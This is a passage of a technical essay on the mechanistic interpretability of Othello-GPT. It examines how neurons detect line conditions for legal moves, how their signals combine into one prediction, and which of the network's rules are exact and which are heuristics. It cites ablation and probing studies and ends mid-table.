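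The argument leaves out the saving from neighbouring squares sharing results. The scan form shares them and needs only about a third as many parts, even though it also has no detector that moves around the board. The obstacle is the depth it requires. Karvonen, in *All of Adam Karvonen's Comments + Replies*, finds it plausible that Othello-GPT is already close to optimal within the limits of its architecture. Nobody has proved that, and the weighted sums above suggest that the legality stage could at least be smaller if the board representation were precise enough.

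In the same thread, the pseudonymous writer gwern described Othello-GPT as perhaps too wide and shallow to show an algorithmic core, and suggested training a "skinny" network on a smaller but more diverse set of games. The counts above suggest giving such a network far fewer than 960 neurons per layer and at least six layers after the board is complete. The narrow layers would favor sharing partial results, and the extra layers would leave room to do so.

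### A network with one position per square

Another commenter suggested giving a picture of the board to a vision transformer, which takes an image cut into patches as input. With one patch per square, the commenter thought, it might learn a translation-invariant rule, meaning one that works the same way everywhere on the board. Karvonen guessed that it would learn an exact algorithm, because Othello-GPT's main difficulty is replaying up to 60 moves with only eight layers, and a picture of the board makes that unnecessary. His reasoning supports an exact algorithm more than a translation-invariant one, since a list of separate checks for every square would also be exact.

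The architecture makes sharing much easier. Each square would have its own vector, the same weights would process all 64, and attention heads could move information between squares. Eight heads that each attend one step in a different direction would perform one bitboard shift per layer. If the heads attended one step away in the first layer, two in the second and four in the third, they could implement doubling, with a fourth layer to read the result. The flat form would also shrink. With 56 heads, one for each direction and each distance up to 7, a single layer could give every square the contents of its lines, and 48 neurons could then check the 48 patterns for the whole board. The network would still run each check 64 times, consistent with the argument about repetition, but it would have to learn each check only once.

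The commenter also asked how each patch's position would be encoded, which would affect what the network has to learn. With explicit row and column coordinates, "one step to the right" means the same thing on every square. If the patches were only numbered in a single sequence, row by row from the top, the step from h3 to a4 would look the same as any other step to the right, and the network would have to learn the equivalent of the masks in bitboard code. With a separately learned label for each square, it would have to learn which squares are neighbours, as Othello-GPT did.

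Work on other board games provides indirect evidence. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's game-playing system, used a convolutional network, which shares weights across squares but combines only nearby squares in each layer. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) argues that this suits chess poorly because distant pieces interact so often, and that attention solves the problem by connecting all squares at once. On an Othello line, a convolution with a 3×3 window would have to pass information one square per layer, like the scan form, while attention could reach the closing disc directly. *AlphaViT* describes vision transformers that play several board games on boards of different sizes with a single set of weights. A list of checks tied to particular squares would be hard to transfer between board sizes, so these agents probably share some of their computation across squares. But their results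 measure how well they play, and a network can play well without computing legality by a translation-invariant rule.

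## How Othello-GPT's neurons detect individual line conditions

If Othello-GPT checks line conditions, it has to learn the checks for each square separately. Researchers have found many neurons that appear to perform these checks. They found some by closely studying the weights and activity of individual neurons, and two larger searches then covered whole layers. There is good evidence that hundreds of neurons detect particular line conditions and that the network's predictions depend on them. The evidence is weaker on how completely these neurons cover the rule and on what the other neurons do.

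### How a neuron computes an AND

Neurons in the legality stage take the residual stream as input, where the board-state stage has stored each square's contents along a few directions. Nanda used two directions per square, one separating empty from occupied and the other separating the mover's discs from the opponent's. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found the same two distinctions with a different kind of probe in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. Their probe learns one vector for each square and one for each possible content (empty, mover or opponent), and combines them to predict each square's contents. The content vectors needed at least two dimensions. Their main axis separates empty from occupied, and the next separates the two players.

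The residual stream after layer 5 seems to contain only one linear copy of the board. Singh and colleagues trained a probe for each square on this stream, and the probes were right 99.4% of the time. They then erased the directions that the probes used and trained new ones, which did no better than guessing.

Suppose the stream stores the contents of square $t$ as two numbers. The first, $e_t$, is 1 if the square is empty and 0 otherwise. The second, $m_t$, is $+1$ for the mover's disc, $-1$ for the opponent's and 0 for an empty square. A neuron can then test the line condition for a3 that runs through b4 and closes on c5 by computing

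$$z = e_{a3} - m_{b4} + m_{c5} - 2$$

| Board | $z$ |
|---|---|
| a3 empty, b4 the opponent's, c5 the mover's | 1 |
| Same, but a3 occupied | 0 |
| Same, but b4 or c5 empty | 0 |
| Same, but b4 or c5 in the wrong colour | −1 |

Boards with more than one fault score 0 or lower. Multiplying the neuron's weights and bias by four makes GELU output almost exactly 4 when the full condition holds and almost exactly 0 otherwise.

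The neuron's input weights would be the "a3 empty" direction, minus the "b4 is the mover's" direction, plus the "c5 is the mover's" direction. Researchers can check this by computing the cosine similarity between the weights and each direction, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The output weights should point in the direction that raises the logit for a3.

### Two neurons examined by hand

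In one real example, Nanda matched the a3 condition to L5N1393, neuron 1393 in layer 5 (counting layers from 0). He compared a 30-move game in which a3 was legal with a copy whose different last move made a3 illegal. He then copied the activity of individual neurons from the legal run into the illegal one. Copying L5N1393 by itself restored 75% of the difference in the logit for a3. When he copied activity in the opposite direction, no single neuron turned out to be necessary. Redundancy would explain both results. Li and colleagues trained the network with dropout, which encourages backups by randomly switching off parts of the network during training.

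Nanda ran 50 games and examined the 1% of moves on which the neuron was most active. On all of them, b4 held an opposing disc and c5 held one of the mover's. The input weights matched this pattern and also indicated that a3 should be empty. About 64% of the neuron's input lay in the space that the board directions span. A random vector would have about a quarter of its squared length there, because the board directions span about 128 of the stream's 512 dimensions. So the neuron's input comes mostly from the board, but a good part of it remains unexplained.

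The label "a3 captures along this diagonal" is close but not exact. Nanda plotted the neuron's activity on many boards, separating those where the line condition held from those where it didn't. Nearly all the high values came from boards where the condition held, so the neuron gives few false alarms. But it misses some cases, since its activity was negative on some boards where the condition held. Nanda suspected that it detects something narrower but did not work out what. The neuron also raises the logit for a3 strongly and for b4 slightly, even though b4 is occupied whenever the neuron is strongly active.

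In *othello gpt 0*, Wong (2025) found a similar neuron, L5N415, in a smaller model trained on 6×6 Othello. The model has 6 million parameters, and its top prediction is legal 99.97% of the time. The neuron's input weights match boards where f2 is empty, f3 is the opponent's and f4 is the mover's, and its output weights raise the logit for f2. On these boards, playing f2 makes a capture at distance 2 down the edge. Wong identified the neuron from its weights alone and did not test its activity or the effect of removing it.

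Wong also noticed that the vector that raises the logit for f2 overlaps with some of the board directions, so the neuron pushes the stream's record of e3 towards "opponent" and of d4 towards "mover". Those two discs would make f2 legal along a diagonal. Boards where f2 is legal often contain such discs, which may explain the overlap. Wong describes it as superposition, in which a network stores so many features in a limited number of dimensions that their directions overlap, and suggests that this is why board probes become less accurate in later layers.

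Overlaps like this make weights easy to misread. Nanda found several layer-4 neurons whose output seemed to record that a certain square was empty, which was puzzling because the network computes that in the first layer. Their output weights matched the vector for that square's logit even better, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, so they were probably promoting the move to that square.

### Several conditions in one neuron

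A neuron can also cover more than one condition for a square, and can do so easily when the conditions lie in the same direction. For example, captures from c3 to the right at distances 2 and 3 involve d3, e3 and f3. The same kind of weighted sum that can check a whole direction exactly can check these two conditions, with weights of 4, 2 and 1 on the three squares and a large penalty if c3 is occupied. The neuron is then active exactly when a move at c3 captures at one of the two distances.

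Conditions in different directions are harder to combine. Consider four boards on which c3 is empty and all squares not listed are identical and allow no capture from c3:

| Board | d3 | e3 | c4 | c5 | Is c3 legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | opponent | mover | empty | empty | yes, to the right |
| B | empty | empty | opponent | mover | yes, downwards |
| C | opponent | empty | opponent | empty | no |
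| D | empty | mover | empty | mover | no |

Boards A and B together contain the same squares with the same contents as C and D. If a neuron's input is a weighted sum of facts about single squares, its inputs on A and B therefore add up to the same total as its inputs on C and D. If the input exceeds the neuron's threshold on both A and B, it must also exceed it on C or D. No neuron of this kind can detect "right or down" without also firing on some board where neither condition holds.

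There are two ways around this. Boards like C and D might be rare enough in real games for the neuron to be nearly always right. Or the neuron might take some of its input from an earlier neuron that has already combined two squares, so that its input isn't limited to single squares. The argument doesn't rule out groups that span several directions in Othello-GPT, but it implies that groups within one direction are easier to learn. Lin and colleagues, who examined the most neurons of this type, show the conditions covered by two of them but don't break down the rest by direction or distance.

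### How many conditions have a detector

Lin and colleagues searched for pattern neurons, which are MLP neurons that are active when any of a set of line conditions for one square holds. They counted a neuron as active when its activation exceeded a threshold, and compared this with whether any of the conditions held on each of 60,000 boards. In the second half of the network, they found 610 neurons that matched the union of a set of conditions with an F1-score above 0.99. They excluded neurons whose conditions belong to more than one square, because some neurons are active on every move of every game and would otherwise count as perfect detectors of "some move is legal".

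A neuron can have a high F1-score for the union and still fail to detect one of its conditions. A neuron with no false alarms can miss almost 2% of the boards it should detect and still score 0.99, and a capture at distance 7 could easily make up less than 2% of the boards in its group. Lin and colleagues therefore also expect high recall for each condition separately, although they give no figure for it. Even 60,000 boards (about a thousand games) may contain few examples of the rarest conditions.

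In layers 4 to 6, 75.2% of all line conditions have at least one pattern neuron that detects them with an F1-score above 0.99. Including all neurons and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raises the figure to 90.6%.

Lin and colleagues give the total as 1,036 and report these percentages as shares "of all patterns", so they presumably divided by 1,036. If so, even a perfect network would score only 92.7%, because the total includes the 76 impossible centre conditions.

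| | If the total is 1,036 | If the total is 960 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions covered at 0.99 | about 779 | about 722 |
| Share of the 960 playable conditions | 81% | 75.2% |
| Conditions covered at 0.9 | about 939 | about 870 |
| Share of the 960 playable conditions | 98% | 90.6% |
| Playable conditions left over at 0.9 | about 21 | about 90 |

The rounded percentages fit either total, so they don't show which reading is right. The wording makes the first reading more likely, which would mean that nearly every playable condition has at least a fairly good detector. Such a detector still makes mistakes. For example, a neuron has an F1-score of 0.9 if one in ten of its detections is false and it misses one in ten of the boards it should detect.

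The 610 neurons average about ten per square, but each playable square has 15 to 18 conditions. Pattern neurons can therefore cover most of these conditions only if many neurons detect more than one.

To test whether the network uses these neurons, Lin and colleagues ablated each one in games that contained at least one of its conditions. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average and raised that of every other square by 0.03%. These figures must be percentage points, because probabilities add up to 1 and a loss of 1.5 points spread over 59 other squares is about 0.025 points each. They found no significant number of pattern neurons in layers 0 to 2, and those in layer 7 lower the logit of the move instead of raising it.

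An average drop of 1.5 percentage points is small. With seven legal moves, each has a probability of about 14%, so removing one neuron lowers the move's probability by roughly a tenth. The move's logit falls by about 0.13, compared with a gap of about 9 between legal and illegal moves. On some of the boards, the move must also have been legal along another line, which would have hidden part of the effect. Still, a single pattern neuron seems to rarely determine whether the network predicts a move.

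### Rules from decision trees

Singh and colleagues started with each neuron and looked for the rule that best describes it, rather than starting with a list of conditions and looking for neurons to match. They used decision trees, which predict a value from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. The questions could be about the contents of any square, which move came last or which discs it flipped. They fitted the trees to data from 6,000 games, allowing at most four questions in a row.

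In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity ($R^2 > 0.7$) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They did better than a weighted sum of the same facts, as one would expect if the neurons compute ANDs, because a weighted sum can't make a fact count only when certain others are also true.

Each tree can be rewritten in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an OR of ANDs. Singh and colleagues divided the tree's end points into high and low activity. Each path to a high-activity end point is an AND of the answers along it, and the neuron's rule is the OR of these paths. Their software can then list the neurons whose rules a given line condition satisfies.

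A path with at most four questions can't fully state any of the 428 playable conditions that involve five or more squares. The limit also affects neurons that cover several short conditions. For example, "c3 captures to the right or downwards at distance 2" depends on five facts, and on some boards a tree has to check all five. Four questions are enough for "c3 captures to the right at distance 2 or 3". The tree checks that c3 is empty and d3 is the opponent's, and then whether f3 is the mover's. If it is, the move is legal as long as e3 isn't empty. Otherwise, the move is legal only if e3 is the mover's.

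So a neuron could implement a long condition perfectly and still score poorly, unless some of the tests rarely matter in real games and a shorter rule does nearly as well. Layer 5 may therefore have more than 913 neurons that follow a rule. Some of the 913 may track recent flips rather than detect legality, because a tree can describe those neurons too.

Singh and colleagues next replaced the well-described neurons with the trees that described them, in several layers at once, excluding layer 7. The network's predictions stayed accurate, and its output probabilities barely changed. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activity, accuracy fell sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what the rest of the network uses from these neurons. But the neurons without a good tree stayed in place throughout, so the experiment doesn't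 show that the trees alone would keep the predictions accurate, and the intact neurons may have compensated for some of the trees' errors.

### Switching off one line

If a neuron detects captures along one line, removing it should make the model worse at predicting a move that depends on that line, but not the same move when it captures along a different line. To test this, Singh and colleagues chose two conditions at distance 2 for each of the 60 playable squares, one on a diagonal towards the centre and one along a row or column, at the same distance from the centre. They randomly picked one as the target and used the other as the control. They then set the neurons whose rules match the target to zero in two groups of positions from 500 games. In the first group, the target condition held but the control did not, and in the second, the control held but the target did not.

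These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block:

| Effect on the move | Only the target line captures | Only the control line captures |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Probability falls below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

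"Only" refers to the two lines under test. The effect is clearly specific to the line, but how specific depends on the measure. The ratio between the columns is about 10 for the most extreme drops and 2 for the average fall in probability.

Switching off the neurons also caused few additional errors. Accuracy on the target positions was still 99.8%, because a legal move's logit usually stays above those of the illegal moves even after it falls. In one example, the logit of a legal move fell from 8.6 to 4.0, while those of the illegal moves were about 2.2.

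Singh and colleagues left the 12 squares around the centre out of this version of the average after seeing weaker results there. With all 60 squares, the share of drops below 1% is 5.8% for the target and 1.5% for the control. Singh and colleagues suggest that the 12 squares have more behaviour in common, but a simpler reason may be that they are the only squares that can capture in all eight directions, and the filter deals with just two. If c3 also captures along a third line, it should keep a high probability even when the ablation completely disables the target line.

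The same problem could partly explain why the effect was incomplete elsewhere. In about two thirds of the target positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of other prediction mechanisms they haven't found. Captures along other lines would produce the same result, and so would ordinary pattern neurons that the trees described too poorly for the software to list. Repeating the experiment only on boards where exactly one line condition holds would separate these explanations.

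The average fall of 0.68 logits in the control positions suggests that some of the neurons are active for both lines, or that they support the move more generally. In either case, matching each neuron to a single line is too simple.

The ablation reduced the move's probability by about four times as much as removing a single pattern neuron did in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two studies chose their positions differently, but it is consistent with several neurons supporting each line. The ablation experiment tested only one target condition per square, always at distance 2, so it covered 60 of the 960 conditions and none of the long ones.

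### The neurons without a short rule

More than half of the neurons in layer 5 have no good tree. Some may implement long conditions or groups that don't fit into four questions. Others may do something else, such as updating the board after a move or tracking how far the game has progressed. Some of the computation may also be spread over groups of neurons and be hard to interpret one neuron at a time, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of their method.

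Dictionary learning can be used to study groups of neurons. It describes a whole layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, and each feature can involve many neurons. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied it to Othello-GPT and found features in the output of the layer-5 MLP that indicate that a particular square is a legal move. When active, such a feature directly raises the logit for that square. This is compatible with separate line detectors, because all the neurons that promote c3 can add to the same direction in the stream. A researcher who studies the layer's combined output may therefore see one feature for c3 where a researcher who studies single neurons finds several lines. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, also found that linear probes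 on the stream after layer 5 can separate legal moves from illegal ones.

In the thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) combined this approach with decision trees in a 6×6 model with six layers. Zhang replaced each MLP with a transcoder, which is much wider but has only a few features active at once, and then fitted trees of up to ten questions to the features. Zhang argues that superposition limited the trees of Singh and colleagues, and that separating the overlapping features first removes the limit. The first layer supports this argument well, with 58.1% of its features matching a tree with an F1-score above 0.99. But the share falls to 4.1% in layer 4 and 1.8% in layer 5, where one would expect most of the legality stage.

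The comparison with Othello-GPT is indirect. Layer 5 is the last layer of Zhang's model, so its counterpart in Othello-GPT may be layer 7, which Singh and colleagues also found hard to describe with simple rules. The tests available to Zhang's trees probably matter too. They cover single squares, recent moves and the total number of legal moves, among other things, but not whether a given line condition holds. A feature that means "this square is legal" would then need a large, unreadable tree, because the tree has to rebuild every line condition from individual squares. Zhang attributes 13–20% of the features to missing descriptions of this general kind. Adding line conditions to the available tests would show how many of the late features only look complicated because they are described one square at a time.

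## How separate line detections become one legal-move prediction

The neurons that detect captures from c3 all add to the same logit. A move to c3 that captures along three lines activates more of them than a move that captures along one, but the two moves should be equally probable. A working legality stage would therefore need more than a full set of perfect line detectors.

### What a plain sum would predict

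Suppose each satisfied line adds 6 to a square's logit. A move with one satisfied line is then about 400 ($e^6$) times as probable as an illegal move, which is reasonable. A second line multiplies that ratio by another 400.

On a board with seven legal moves, where one captures along two lines and the other six along one line each, the plain sum would give the first move 98.5% of the probability and the others about 0.24% each. The average training loss on this board would be 5.16, compared with 1.95 for the ideal output. Spreading the probability evenly over all 60 squares, without using any information about the board, would give a lower loss of 4.09.

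Accuracy would not reveal the problem, because both of the usual accuracy measures for Othello-GPT check only whether legal moves rank above illegal ones. The network's top prediction would be legal, and its top seven predictions would be exactly the seven legal moves. The early observation by Li and colleagues that a move with two capturing lines is still predicted after one of them is changed would not reveal it either, since a plain sum would halve the move's score but keep it above the illegal ones.

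The correct function has to saturate. The first satisfied line must raise a move's logit by the whole gap between illegal and legal moves, about 9 logits in the games Nanda examined, and any further satisfied lines must add nothing.

### Ways to cap the sum

A single neuron's activity can't level off, because GELU has a floor near zero but no ceiling. This is a problem even for a neuron that covers one direction. For example, a weighted sum with weights of 4, 2 and 1 on d3, e3 and f3 detects captures from c3 to the right at distance 2 or 3. If d3 is the opponent's and e3 is the mover's, the move captures at distance 2 whatever f3 holds, but the sum is 3 if f3 is the mover's, 2 if it is the opponent's and 1 if it is empty. The neuron would perfectly separate captures from non-captures, yet give c3 up to three times as much support depending on f3, which is irrelevant to this capture. An F1-score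 doesn't measure this variation, since it only counts whether the activity is above a threshold. A second neuron can remove the variation by subtracting whatever exceeds 1.

Captures in different directions need a correction after the detectors have added up their results. Let $N$ be the number of directions in which a move captures, and let each add $k$ to the logit. A neuron in a later layer can read the total and start subtracting at some threshold $\theta$, which is greater than 0 and at most 1:

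$$kN - k\max(0,\,N-\theta) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } N = 0 \\ k\theta & \text{if } N \geq 1 \end{cases}$$

With $k = 9$, two choices of threshold give these results:

| Directions that capture | Sum from the detectors | After correction, $\theta = 1$ | After correction, $\theta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 45 | 9 | 4.5 |

The two columns are equal for every legal move. The lower threshold loses half the signal, but each detector could make up for this by adding 18. One correcting neuron per square is enough, so the correction takes 60 neurons and one extra layer.

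The network could also use the activation function's floor at zero to cap each square's score. Every square would start with a high score, and one neuron per square would compute $\max(0,\,1-N)$, where $N$ is the number of lines that capture, and lower the score by 9 times that amount. The neuron would be active only when no line captures, so capturing lines beyond the first would not change the score.

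Normalisation can't by itself make two legal moves on the same board equally probable. The softmax adjusts for the number of legal moves on a board, but it doesn't even out their probabilities. Before the final matrix, LayerNorm rescales the whole residual stream to a standard size, which multiplies all differences between logits by the same factor. If c3's logit is 6 above d3's and both are at least 9 above those of the illegal squares, halving the scale reduces the first gap to 3, which still makes c3 about 20 times as probable as d3. It also halves the gap between legal and illegal moves, which the network needs. Nanda lists whether LayerNorm ever does useful non-linear work in Othello-GPT as an open question. To even out moves on one board, any such work would have to happen before the last layer's neurons, by changing their inputs.

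### Suppression in the last layer

The pattern neurons in layer 7, which lower a move's logit, could be making such a correction. Lin and colleagues found that ablating one raises the move's probability by 15% on average. The neurons' output vectors also point against the move's logit, and nearly all score below −0.8 on what is probably cosine similarity.

If the 15% means percentage points, as it must for the corresponding figures in the middle layers, the effect is large. On a board with seven legal moves, it would raise a move's probability from about 14% to 29%, an increase of roughly 0.9 logits. By comparison, removing a promoting neuron lowers a move's logit by about 0.13.

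Lin and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that the suppression comes from the training target, which rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves. These neurons match their line conditions with an F1-score above 0.99, so they must be active even on boards where only one line captures and there is no excess to remove. The column for $\theta = 0.5$ shows that this is compatible with perfect levelling. Levelling requires the suppression to grow with each additional capturing line. A neuron that lowered every legal move by the same amount would leave the differences between them unchanged and only bring them closer to illegal moves. The published average combines boards with one capturing line and boards with several, so it can't show whether the suppression grows with the number of lines.

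Nanda had earlier seen similar behaviour and explained it differently. He had found neuron L5N1393 through a pair of games, one ending with a3 legal and the other with a3 illegal. In each game, a single layer-7 neuron strongly lowered the logit for a3. It was apparently a different neuron each time, because two layer-7 neurons accounted for differences of +2.43 and −2.47 between the games, which almost cancelled out. When he copied the activity of L5N1393 from the legal game into the illegal one, both suppressing neurons became much weaker. This helps explain why L5N1393 restored more of the logit than its own output vector could account for.

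Nanda guessed that layer 7, the last layer, was mostly compensating for dropout. It would keep the output steady if it counteracted strong evidence, and did so less when dropout had removed some of that evidence.

The two explanations describe nearly the same computation, in which the last layer removes support above a certain level. Lin and colleagues attribute the excess to additional lines, while Nanda attributes it to backup neurons that happen to be working. One mechanism could handle both, since a neuron that reads the total responds the same way whether two lines or two copies of one detector produced it. Training a network without dropout, which Nanda recommends for other reasons, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the suppression remained at full strength, the uniform target would be the better explanation.

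Singh and colleagues thought that layer 7, which their decision trees described poorly, was cleaning up the final output. One would expect this of a levelling layer, because the total support for c3 depends on every line through c3, and a tree that checks four individual squares can't reconstruct that total.

### What remains after an ablation

A cap also affects how to interpret ablation results. If the detectors' combined support exceeds the cap, removing a few of them has little effect. Once the remaining support falls below the cap, the logit drops quickly.

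Singh and colleagues give three examples of ablating the neurons that match one line condition, all for the same square:

| Logit of the legal move after ablation | Logits of illegal moves | Counted as a correct prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.05 | about 2.2 | yes |
| 2.60 | about 2.3 | yes |
| 1.61 | some are higher | no |

In the first example, the logit was 8.56 before the ablation. The ablation cut the move's lead over the illegal squares from 6.4 to 1.9, so about 30% of the lead survived. Almost none of it survived in the second example, and in the third the network scored the move like an illegal one. The redundancy is therefore partial and varies from board to board. Full redundancy would have kept the logit near 8.56, while no redundancy would have dropped it to the level of the illegal squares every time.

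The first example also shows that the accuracy measure is very lenient, since the prediction counts as correct even though the move keeps just over 1% of its original probability.

Redundant detectors whose combined output is capped could explain much of the incomplete effect that Singh and colleagues attribute to undiscovered prediction mechanisms, though there is some evidence that other mechanisms also affect the logit.

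One path runs through the last layer's attention heads. When Nanda broke the logits down by component, the three largest contributors were the attention in layer 7 and the MLPs in layers 5 and 6. In his pair of games, one head had most of the effect, but he could not work out what it did. Ablating MLP neurons in layers 5 and 6 leaves such a head in place, although it may be passing on information that depends on those neurons.

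The board representation may also contribute directly. In a follow-up on the 6×6 model, Wong (2025) found that the vectors that raise the logits for a1 and f2 overlap strongly with board directions. For a1, these are the directions for "a1 is empty", "b2 is the opponent's" and "c3 is the mover's". A board with those contents would then add to the score for a1 without any neuron checking the full condition. Because each direction would add to the score separately, an opposing disc on b2 would give a1 some support even with c3 empty, and later neurons would have to cancel it. Wong did not measure how much the overlap adds to the logit, and suggests it could be harmless. Once the network has computed which moves are legal, it no longer needs an accurate board, so the two kinds of information can share directions.

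Experiments that edit the board representation show that the model can separate legal from illegal moves without giving all the legal ones equal probability. Nanda's edits made new moves legal, but these moves usually got somewhat lower logits than moves that were already legal. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, got a cleaner result from a retrained model with the same architecture. In one example, changing the colour of two discs in the representation at a single layer gave the newly legal moves the same probability as the other legal moves. So the later layers can equalise the probabilities of legal moves even for a board that never occurred in the game, at least when the edit has the right strength.

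Baldwin then overwrote the entire residual stream after a middle layer with a vector built from another game's board. In the example shown, the network still clearly separated that board's legal moves from its illegal ones, but the legal moves no longer had even probabilities. A cap would produce this unevenness if the vector activated some detectors too weakly to reach the cap. The attention heads were also still bringing in information from the original game, which may have contributed.

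### Counting the satisfied lines

To test whether the network computes a true OR or a sum of evidence, one can compare the predicted probability of each legal move on a board with the number of directions in which that move captures. A true OR would give the same probability to moves with one, two or five capturing lines, while a sum would give higher probabilities to moves with more lines.

The comparison has to be between moves on the same board, because the number of legal moves and the scale set by LayerNorm vary from board to board. It also has to allow for differences between squares. The 12 squares around the centre have the most capturing directions, and the network might score them differently for unrelated reasons. A regression can handle both:

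$$z_{s} = a_{\text{board}} + c_{s} + b\,\big(N(s) - 1\big)$$

Here $z_s$ is the logit of a legal move to $s$, $a_{\text{board}}$ is a constant for each board, and $c_s$ is a constant for each square. A true OR has $b = 0$, and the plain sum in the first example has $b = 6$. A negative $b$ would mean the network overcorrects. The effects of two, three and more lines are also worth estimating separately, because a cap could work for two lines but fail for five, a much rarer case in training.

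Researchers could also test the explanation by Lin and colleagues directly by applying the final matrix to the residual stream after each layer and measuring $b$ there. If layer 7 does the levelling, $b$ should be clearly positive after layer 6 and close to zero at the output, and ablating the suppressing neurons should raise it again.

Nobody appears to have published this test, although it needs only the existing model and a few thousand random games. Cao and colleagues use a similar method. They sort illegal moves by the rule they break and track the probability of each type through the game, but they do not sort legal moves by the number of capturing lines. The ablation test by Singh and colleagues excluded boards where the target and control lines both captured. On those boards, removing one line's detectors should leave the move's logit unchanged if the model computes a true OR, but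 should lower it by as much as when the line captures alone if the model computes a sum.

An indirect limit comes from Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, who trained networks with Othello-GPT's architecture on several variants of the game. They compared each network's output $Q$ with the ideal distribution $P$, using

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel U)}$$

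where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another and $U$ spreads the probability evenly over all 65 possible outputs. A perfect network scores 1 and an uninformed one scores 0. Unlike accuracy, this score falls when legal moves are uneven. On the board with seven legal moves, the plain sum would score about −0.44. The network that Chawla and colleagues trained on standard Othello averages 0.995.

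That means the network can, on average, give only slightly higher logits to moves that capture along several lines. Suppose two of seven legal moves do so, and the whole shortfall from 1 comes from their higher logits. Their logits would then be about 0.3 higher, making each about 1.4 times as probable as each of the other five, whereas the plain sum would make it 400 times as probable. Part of the shortfall must have other causes, such as probability on illegal moves, so the typical difference is probably smaller. Because the figure is an average, there could still be large errors on rare boards, including those where a move captures in five or more directions. The figure also comes from a retrained network. For Othello-GPT itself, Nanda observed that legal moves had nearly identical log-probabilities in the games he examined. This supports the same conclusion, but his observation doesn't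 separate the moves by how many lines they capture along.

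## Where the computation is exact and where it relies on fallible rules

Calling Othello-GPT's rules a "bag of heuristics" implies that they are local, that there are many of them, and that they can be wrong. Only the possibility of error makes them heuristics, since the 960 checks of the flat form are also local and numerous but never wrong.

Whether a rule can be wrong depends on what the network concludes from it. Researchers have found or suspect these rules in Othello-GPT:

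| What the network detects | What it could conclude | When the conclusion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All parts of a line condition hold | The move is legal | Never |
| The square has an occupied neighbour | The move is legal | Whenever no line captures |
| The game is in a late phase | A corner or edge move is legal | Often |
| A square's token has appeared in the move list | The square is occupied | Never |
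| The last move was e1, and e2 and e3 are occupied | e2, e3 and e4 belong to the player who just moved | When e1 captured only along other lines and e2 or e3 belongs to the other player |

A perfect line detector is guaranteed to give the right answer only if the network's internal board is correct. If that board has a disc in the wrong colour, the detector can give a wrong answer, but the fault lies in the board-state stage.

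A neuron can also be less reliable than the rule it approximates. L5N1393, for example, misses some boards where its line condition for a3 holds. By itself, the neuron is only a heuristic for whether the condition holds, even though the condition guarantees that a3 is legal. The network can still be exact if other neurons detect the boards that L5N1393 misses.

### Weak evidence about legal moves

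In the starting position, all 12 squares around the centre have an occupied neighbour, but only four of them are legal. Lin and colleagues suspect that Othello-GPT still uses an occupied neighbour as a sign that an empty square is legal. When they applied the network's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer, illegal empty squares next to a disc tended to have higher logits than other illegal squares. Line detectors would produce the same pattern if they responded weakly to partly satisfied conditions, because the first disc of a line must be next to the square being played.

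If the network does use the rule, the rule can't lift an illegal move above a legal one, because every legal move gets the same bonus. Only differences between logits matter, so raising every square with an occupied neighbour by 3 has the same effect as lowering every other square by 3. Lowering those squares applies an exact rule, because a square with no occupied neighbour is never legal. Among squares with occupied neighbours, only the line detectors separate legal moves from illegal ones.

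Lin and colleagues also found "clock neurons", such as neuron 18 in layer 0, whose activity depends more on the move number than on which moves the players made. These neurons appear to respond to the positional encoding, the part of the input that marks each move's place in the move list. Lin and colleagues hypothesize that the neurons raise or lower the scores of certain squares according to the phase of the game. Corners and edges, for example, are more likely to be legal later in the game.

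This rule is exact for the first two moves, when no edge or corner move can be legal because the discs spread outwards by at most one ring of squares per move. After that, the move number is only statistical evidence of legality. Unlike the bonus for having a neighbour, a bonus for corners could lift an illegal corner above a legal move elsewhere, but it would have to be large because legal and illegal moves are usually about 9 logits apart. A smaller bonus would make the logits of legal moves uneven unless later neurons cancelled it. How the network uses its clock neurons is still unknown, but the move number would be most useful in the early layers, before the network has computed which player owns each disc.

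### Who owns the discs below e1?

The board-state stage also has an exact part. Discs never leave the board, so a playable square is occupied if and only if its token has appeared in the move list. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a research note by the project behind Lin and colleagues' post, describes how the network tracks this. The latest token marks its own square as occupied, and some attention heads in layer 0 pass the same information about earlier tokens to later positions. Nanda and colleagues found that the vectors these heads write point roughly opposite to the "empty" directions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. Their probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the layer 0 heads and 98.9% after them.

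Ownership is harder because captures keep changing it. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one fallible rule to the neuron L1N421. The note's squares A4 to D4 are e1 to e4 in standard notation if it counts columns from 0, as Nanda's code does. When the last move was e1 and neither e2 nor e3 is empty, the neuron pushes the network's record of e2, e3 and e4 towards "opponent". That label is correct for discs that the move to e1 has just captured, because it is now the other player's turn.

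The note follows this neuron through 50 games:

| After the move to e1 | Games | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
| e2 and e3 both belong to the player who just moved | 37 | active, correct |
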